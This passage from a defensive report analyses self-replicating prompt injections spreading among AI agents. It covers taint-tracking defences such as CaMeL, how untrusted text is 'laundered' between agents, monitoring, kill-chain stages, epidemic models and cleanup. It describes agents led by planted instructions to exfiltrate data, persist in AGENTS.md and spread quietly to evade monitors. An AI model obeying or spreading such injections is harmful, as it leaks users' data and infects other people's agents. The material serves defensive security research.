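The software has to check every read. This is hard for an agent that can run commands, because almost any program can open a file and print its contents. Zha and Wang acknowledge that if no central program controls all access, the operating system or container would have to enforce the rule. Files also have to keep their labels between sessions and when somebody renames them. A search index or automatic preview that drops the label could let an injection back into a model's context.

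Treating everything as tainted after an untrusted read is easier to enforce but harder to work with. If a user asks an assistant to answer an email, the assistant has to read the email first. It then loses its high-risk permissions, which include sending messages, so it can't send the answer.

An email assistant therefore needs an exception. RTW-A allows the software to ask the user for approval instead of refusing an action, but step 3 of the proof relies on a refusal, so the theorem doesn't cover a reply the user has approved. The safety of that reply would depend on the user noticing the injection.

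A planner like the one in FIDES offers another way to let the assistant reply to Ben. The decision to reply comes from the user's request, so it is trusted, and only the text of the reply is tainted. A policy that checks only the decision would allow the reply, but it would also let through any injection in the text.

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of the three frameworks. They report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and that the agents still handled requests, updated their memory and sent messages. They don't say how many ordinary tasks the agents completed with and without the defence, and they won't publish how much delay it adds until the maintainers have had time to respond. Without those figures, it is hard to accept that RTW-A leaves normal work undisturbed, especially since CaMeL completes fewer than half of its tasks in recent tests.

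### Forwarding an infected message as data

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send three emails to somebody on Slack. FIDES can do this safely, in the sense that the planner never sees the emails and the user made the decision to send them. But if one of the emails contains a self-replicating prompt, the recipient gets a complete copy, even though the sender's agent did only what the user asked. If the recipient's agent has no such protection, it may obey the prompt and start spreading it.

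Summarising the emails first doesn't close this gap. The model that writes the summary can still follow an injection, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make it return an empty summary. The email could also make the model copy the injection into the summary. A stricter policy could require the contents of every message to be trusted, but then nobody could forward mail from outside. A rule limiting who may read an email's contents might stop the message if the recipient wasn't on the original email, but it would also stop harmless forwards to that person.

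Evaluations of single agents can treat this kind of copying as harmless. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test of TACIT, a system similar to CaMeL. A user asked for a room at one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, including the planted text. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. The paper attributes that result to the benchmark's scoring, since the policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user. Costa and colleagues likewise discounted attacks that changed an agent's text without changing its actions. This is reasonable when testing whether an attacker controls the agent, but a self-replicating prompt needs the agent to reproduce its text in order to spread.

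#### When every agent has CaMeL

The label can also get lost between two protected agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL but with no policies on the data. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had its reader summarise the result, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with the injected instruction, in its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

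Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next. They prove that in any team where one agent calls another as a tool, if any tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan. The proof assumes that an agent can use one tool's result in its call to the next, as most agents can.

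Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. A coordinator might write "send the attached text to the attached recipient" and put both values in variables that the next agent's planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. The variables keep their labels when they pass to the next agent.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with a separate copy of CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate copies involved boundary laundering. The attacks were fairly weak, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so multi-CaMeL's design is more impressive than its test result.

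On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so better planners may make the method more practical.

#### Agents outside the system

Multi-CaMeL works for a team of agents that has one coordinator and runs the same software throughout. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that write to each other as equals, as email assistants in different companies do. A company can't rely on a label that a stranger's software has attached to a message, but it can protect its own agents, whatever the sender does, by labelling all incoming mail as untrusted, including mail from people the user knows.

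Forwarding by protected agents would probably add little to an outbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one infected agent would infect five others if none had protection, and that 60 percent of agents now track labels and never obey an injection. Two of the five would still be infected. If each of the other three has a one in ten chance of forwarding the message to another agent, they forward 0.3 copies on average. Only 40 percent of those copies reach an unprotected agent, so forwarding adds 0.12 infections to the original two if every such copy works.

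R is then about 2.1, and almost all of it comes from agents without protection. In this example, more than 80 percent of agents would have to track labels for the outbreak to die out. Until then, a protected agent can pass the prompt to somebody else's agent without showing any sign of infection, because it has done only what its user asked.

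## Monitoring many agents and containing an outbreak

An agent can pass on a self-replicating prompt while doing exactly what its user asked, so its owner and its guardrail may both miss it. Someone who can see the traffic of many agents is more likely to spot it, because the same text keeps appearing in different places. Operators can then isolate and clean the infected agents, which shortens *D*, the time an agent stays infectious, although monitoring doesn't prevent the first infections.

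### What only a view across agents can reveal

Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and one of them repeats a paragraph from a customer's email in its reply. On its own, the reply looks like an ordinary quotation, which is why guardrails such as Virtual Donkey flag so many harmless messages. A program that records all 500 agents' messages can trace where the paragraph goes next. If Ana's agent sent it to Ben's, Ben's sent it to four others, and those four sent it on again, recipients keep becoming senders. A newsletter also reaches hundreds of mailboxes, but it comes from one sender and few recipients forward it.

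To find such chains, the monitor can compute a fingerprint (a short code) for each sequence of several words and count how many agents received a sequence before they sent it. Exact fingerprints miss reworded text, such as the direct messages in *AgentWorm*, which changed at every hop. But links and skill names stay the same from hop to hop, so the monitor only has to count how many agents open the same new address or install the same new skill within an hour.

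Edits to the files that agents reload may be the clearest sign of an outbreak. An owner's AGENTS.md can go for months without a change. If 40 agents add nearly the same lines to theirs in one morning, the only likely innocent explanation is a company-wide update, and the administrator would know about that. This check also catches agents that spread the prompt without doing other harm, which a monitor looking for damage would miss. It can't catch an infection like Morris II, which never touches those files.

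An attacker who expects such a monitor can make the prompt spread slowly, for instance by sending itself only in replies or to one new recipient a day. This avoids a sudden burst of similar messages, but it also lowers *c*, the number of agents reached per cycle, and gives defenders more time.

The monitor creates risks of its own. Its records contain private correspondence from the whole company, and fingerprints only partly solve this because someone can guess a short text and check whether its fingerprint matches. A monitor that is itself an agent could be infected by the messages it inspects. The monitor should therefore be ordinary code, or a model that has no tools and can return only a fixed set of answers.

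### What to log at each stage

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides prompt-based attacks into a seven-stage "promptware kill chain", named after a model that security teams use for conventional break-ins. An attack can skip or combine stages. The countermeasures in the table come mainly from that paper. The paper contains little about logging, so the middle column is inferred from what happens at each stage.

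| Stage | What an operator could log | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access: the injection enters the context | The source of every text the agent reads | Input filters, or a plan fixed before the agent reads anything |
| Privilege escalation: the model sets aside its rules | Refusals and guardrail warnings | Training, marking of untrusted text |
| Reconnaissance: the prompt gets the model to look for useful files and tools | Unusual searches of files, tools and contacts | No specific countermeasure listed |
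| Persistence: the injection survives in memory or stored documents | Every change to memory and instruction files | Approval of changes, regular resets, cleaning of stored documents |
| Command and control: the agent fetches new orders from the attacker | Repeated visits to one outside address | Filters on the pages it fetches |
| Lateral movement: the injection reaches other agents, programs or users | Recipients, and fingerprints of what they receive | Detection of copied text, limited tools, isolation of sensitive data |
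| Actions on objective: the attacker's task runs | Every tool call with its arguments | Sandboxing, approval, checks of each action against the user's goal |

Command and control depends on persistence, because an agent that loses the injected prompt also loses the location it fetches new instructions from. Protecting the files that the agent reloads therefore interrupts both stages.

Operators can also plant canary tokens, unique markers hidden in private data. If a marker appears in outgoing traffic, the data has leaked. The alarm comes too late to stop the agent from reading the data, but false alarms are rare.

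Among the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues examined, lateral movement occurred in none of the three from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Many of these were researchers' demonstrations, so the increase partly reflects what researchers chose to try. Lateral movement also includes more than self-replication, such as an agent starting another program on the same device.

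Developers have paid much less attention to this stage than to the first two. The analysis lists only three countermeasures against lateral movement, and two of them deal with movement within a single device. The third, aimed at spread to other people's agents, is to detect copied text, as Virtual Donkey does. Xiao's test showed that such a detector misses many infectious replies, so it isn't enough on its own.

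#### How MITRE classifies self-replication

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is still updated and gives security teams common names for what they find. Its entry for self-replicating prompts is *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* (AML.T0061).

PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, a third-party copy of MITRE's entry, lists the technique under the goal of persistence. It gives the maturity as "demonstrated", with Morris II as the case study. Persistence is a slightly odd category for the technique, because a prompt can spread within a single session, and MITRE has had a separate category for lateral movement since October 2025.

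PromptRiskDB lists guardrails, instructions to the model and training as countermeasures. All three depend on a model or filter recognising the text, and none limits where an agent can write or send. MITRE recommends logging prompts and tool calls, but its list of what logs can reveal doesn't include self-replication.

The infection in *AgentWorm* would also fall under other MITRE entries, including one for planting instructions in an agent's memory or a chat thread and another for changing an agent's configuration, which can affect every agent that shares it. A team that files each event under a different entry could miss that they belong to one outbreak.

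### An epidemic in which owners clean their agents

*AgentWorm* models how quickly operators would have to respond to an outbreak among 40,000 connected agents, about the number of active OpenClaw instances. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts *c* others and infects each with probability *p*, while owners clean a share *g* of the infected agents. A cleaned agent can be infected again, so epidemiologists would call this an SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) model.

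While infections are still rare, each infected agent becomes 1 + c × p infected agents in a cycle, and cleaning leaves a share 1 − g of them. The outbreak shrinks if

(1 + c × p) × (1 − g) < 1

which is the same as

c × p < g / (1 − g)

This agrees with the formula R = c × p × D. If owners clean a fraction g of infected agents before each round of contacts, an infected agent stays infectious for an average of (1 − g) / g cycles. That is 19 cycles when they clean 5 percent and one cycle when they clean half.

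With five contacts per cycle, *p* has to be below about 1 percent for an outbreak to die out when *g* is 5 percent. When *g* is 50 percent, *p* has to be below 20 percent. If it is higher, the outbreak grows until new infections balance the cleaning, at which point the infected share of all agents is

1 − ln(1 / (1 − g)) / ln(1 + c × p)

The first row of the table uses the average success rate measured in *AgentWorm*, 63 percent, and the second uses the rate for the most resistant model. The other rows show the effect of fewer contacts or a better filter.

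| Contacts *c* | Infection chance *p* | Infected if owners clean 5% per cycle | Infected if they clean 50% | Share they must clean to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 96% | 51% | 76% |
| 5 | 40% | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| 5 | 10% | 87% | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 90% | 0% | 39% |
| 1 | 10% | 46% | 0% | 9% |

Occasional cleaning barely helps against a highly infectious prompt, and even cleaning half the infected agents every cycle leaves about half the population infected. *AgentWorm* concludes that only a control such as the sandbox, which keeps the injection out of the reloaded files, can reliably contain the outbreak. However, the table also shows that cutting contacts from five to one, or *p* from 63 to 10 percent, roughly halves the share of infected agents that must be cleaned each cycle, and doing both reduces it to 9 percent.

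With the most compliant model, where *p* is 84 percent, the number of infected agents would grow by a factor of 5.2 per cycle before cleaning. One infected agent would become about 5 after one cycle, 27 after two, 141 after three and 731 after four, so responding one cycle later would mean cleaning about five times as many agents.

#### Which way the assumptions push the result

The model assumes uniform mixing: any agent is equally likely to contact any other. Real agents mostly message the same few others, so many messages go to agents that are already infected, and the outbreak grows more slowly than projected. But an agent that exchanges messages with hundreds of others tends to catch the infection early and spread it widely. A few such agents can keep an outbreak going even when the average agent has too few contacts to sustain it.

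The infected share stays so high because cleaned agents are reinfected. In the model, a cleaned agent is as vulnerable as before, which is too pessimistic if the owner also turns on a sandbox or blocks the injection. But the model also assumes that cleaning works. If an owner restores AGENTS.md but overlooks a copy in the agent's memory, the agent is still infected, so the true *g* can be lower than an estimate based on the number of repairs.

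The value of *p* comes from laboratory tests, and *AgentWorm* predicts slower spread in real channels, partly because some owners have changed the default settings. But *p* could also be too low. It counts an infection only if the attacker's task ran, so it leaves out asymptomatic carriers, which pass the injection on without running the task. The model would therefore predict no outbreak among agents with command restrictions, although most of them still passed the injection on. The attacks also used fixed templates, which an adaptive attacker might improve on.

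The number of contacts is also an assumption, and a cycle has no fixed length. If agents check for messages every half hour, cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle means finding and repairing that many every half hour. People can't work that fast across thousands of machines, so at least the isolation would have to be automatic.

### Defences that act on the whole network

Agent Smith, an attack published in 2024, spreads through an image with small alterations that make agents retrieve it often and follow the attacker's instructions. The agents chat in random pairs, where one agent picks an image from its album and asks a question about it, and the other answers and keeps the image.

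Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, describe this spread with a model much like the one above. If *x* is the infected share, *p* the chance that an infected agent infects its partner, and *g* the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round, then the share in the next round is

x + ½ × p × x × (1 − x) − g × x

The factor is ½ because an agent passes on an image only when it asks the question, which it does in half of the rounds. The infection therefore dies out if defenders can keep *p* below twice *g*, though this condition doesn't show how to do that.

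#### Cowpox: a cure that spreads

Cowpox, published in 2025, tries to reach that target by releasing a second image, the cure, which agents are more likely to retrieve than the infected one. The cure spreads through the same conversations and displaces the infection, but only if it passes between agents more readily.

Ma and colleagues reran the attack with and without the Cowpox defence in simulations of 128 agents, four of them infected at the start. With the model LLaVA-1.5 and no defence, the attack had reached at least 95 percent of the agents by round 12. With Cowpox, the infected share peaked at 41 percent and fell to 7 percent by round 24, but 95 percent of agents still caught the infection at some point in the 64 rounds. With another model, Qwen2-VL, 67 percent of agents were infected in round 24 even with Cowpox.

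These figures come from the developers of a rival defence, and the results for two other models are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The reruns also used the ordinary attack, so they don't show how Cowpox would fare against an attack image designed to be retrieved more often than the cure.

As a side effect of the cure, agents keep choosing the same image. By the end of the main test, the cumulative variety of the images they retrieved was 42 percent of normal, compared with 27 percent under the attack alone. For text agents, a cure of this kind would itself be a self-replicating prompt, and it would change agents whose owners had never agreed to it.

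#### Graph-based isolation in G-Safeguard

G-Safeguard, also from 2025, represents the agents as points in a graph and their messages as lines between them. A neural network uses this graph to mark the agents that appear compromised, and the program then cuts connections through which they could influence the others.

This defence suits a team of agents with one operator who can see every message and cut any connection. Wrongly isolating the coordinator, for example, would stop the whole team. Like other detectors that learn from examples, the defence needs testing against an attacker who keeps revising messages until they look like normal teamwork.

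#### A 2026 successor that cleans each agent

Ma and colleagues' own defence, FLP, doesn't spread a cure or require a central monitor. Each agent checks itself before it talks to others:

1. The agent simulates several conversations with itself, playing characters with different personalities.
2. The program measures how varied the chosen images and the answers are. A healthy agent's choices depend on the character it plays, whereas an infected one keeps returning to the same image.
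3. If both measures are unusually low, the program treats the agent as infected.
4. If the agent's behaviour has just changed sharply, the program deletes the newest image and chat record. Otherwise it splits the album in half and tests each part, repeating this until the suspect group has at most three images, which it then deletes.

In the main tests, at most 5.5 percent of agents ever became infected. The attacks varied in strength but weren't designed to evade the check. An attacker who knows about FLP could try an image that agents retrieve less often, so that their behaviour stays varied. That would slow the spread but might not stop it.

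The self-check roughly doubled the running time with four characters and quadrupled it with eight. It also flagged between 5.7 and 7.1 percent of healthy agents in tests where 70 percent of agents were infected. If only four of 128 agents were infected, a similar rate would produce about eight false alarms and at most four correct detections.

All of these experiments used small models that interpret images, and gave attackers full access to one of the agents. They are weak evidence about how well the same methods would contain a written prompt spreading among email assistants.

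### Cleaning up after an outbreak

Quarantine should come first. The operator stops infected agents from sending messages, writing to shared files and running on timers, and keeps a copy of their files and logs for the investigation. In the epidemic model, if half of 40,000 agents are infected and owners clean 50 percent of the infected agents per cycle while messages continue to flow, the infected share stays near half. If all agents stop sending messages, the same cleaning rate takes about 15 cycles to bring the expected number of infected agents below one.

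Operators next restore the instruction and memory files from versions that predate the infection. Yesterday's backup may already contain the injection, so they need the log of file changes to find the earliest suspicious edit. Ma and colleagues compared ways of cleaning 1,000 agents, 800 of which had one or two infected images. Deleting the newest half of each album removed only 51.7 percent of the infected images, because some had been there longer. FLP's search removed 97.7 percent and kept 80.6 percent of the harmless ones. Deleting everything also removes the infection, but the agent loses all it has learned.

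Restored agents will soon be infected again if the carrier is still in a mailbox, shared document, chat channel or code repository. Deleting the original email may not be enough, because the search index may hold a copy, other people may have quoted it, and a backup may restore it later. MITRE also describes false entries hidden inside a genuine record. To remove such an entry, an operator would have to edit the record or delete all of it.

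Before reconnecting the agents, the operator should close the route the injection used, for instance by blocking a link or making AGENTS.md read-only, and replace any passwords or access keys that an infected agent could have copied. Reconnecting a few agents at a time limits the damage if the clean-up missed something.

An outbreak can regrow from a few missed agents. If operators try to clean 1,000 infected agents but miss 2.3 percent, the share of images that FLP missed, 23 remain infected. If R is still 3, those 23 lead to 69 new infections, then 207, 621 and 1,863. If they have brought R down to 0.5, the same 23 lead to only about 23 more in total before the outbreak ends.

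### Why nobody sees the whole outbreak

A company can trace a prompt among its own agents, but not after an email carries it to a customer or supplier. The company doesn't know whether the recipient uses an agent, whether that agent followed the prompt, or whom it emailed next. If the prompt later returns from another company, it looks like a new attack.

A company that monitors only its own agents can think an outbreak is under control when it is still growing. Suppose each infected agent infects an average of 0.6 agents in its own company and 0.8 elsewhere. Every company sees its internal outbreaks die out, because 0.6 is below 1. But R, the average number of agents each infected agent infects across all companies, is 1.4, so new copies keep arriving however well each company cleans up.

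A large email provider handles messages for many companies, and a model provider processes text for many agents, so both can see more of an outbreak than most businesses. But an outbreak can cross from one provider to another, and encryption, privacy rules or contracts may prevent a provider from keeping or comparing its customers' messages. A model provider may also see a copied paragraph without knowing which agent will receive it.

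Companies could share fingerprints of infected text, malicious links and the names of poisoned skills, as they already share information about computer viruses. Links and names are the easiest to match. Fingerprints fail when the wording changes, and sharing a precise description of the text instead could reveal confidential correspondence or give other attackers a working prompt. Recipients would have to verify reports before blocking anything automatically, because an attacker could submit the fingerprint of a common email disclaimer and get thousands of legitimate messages blocked.
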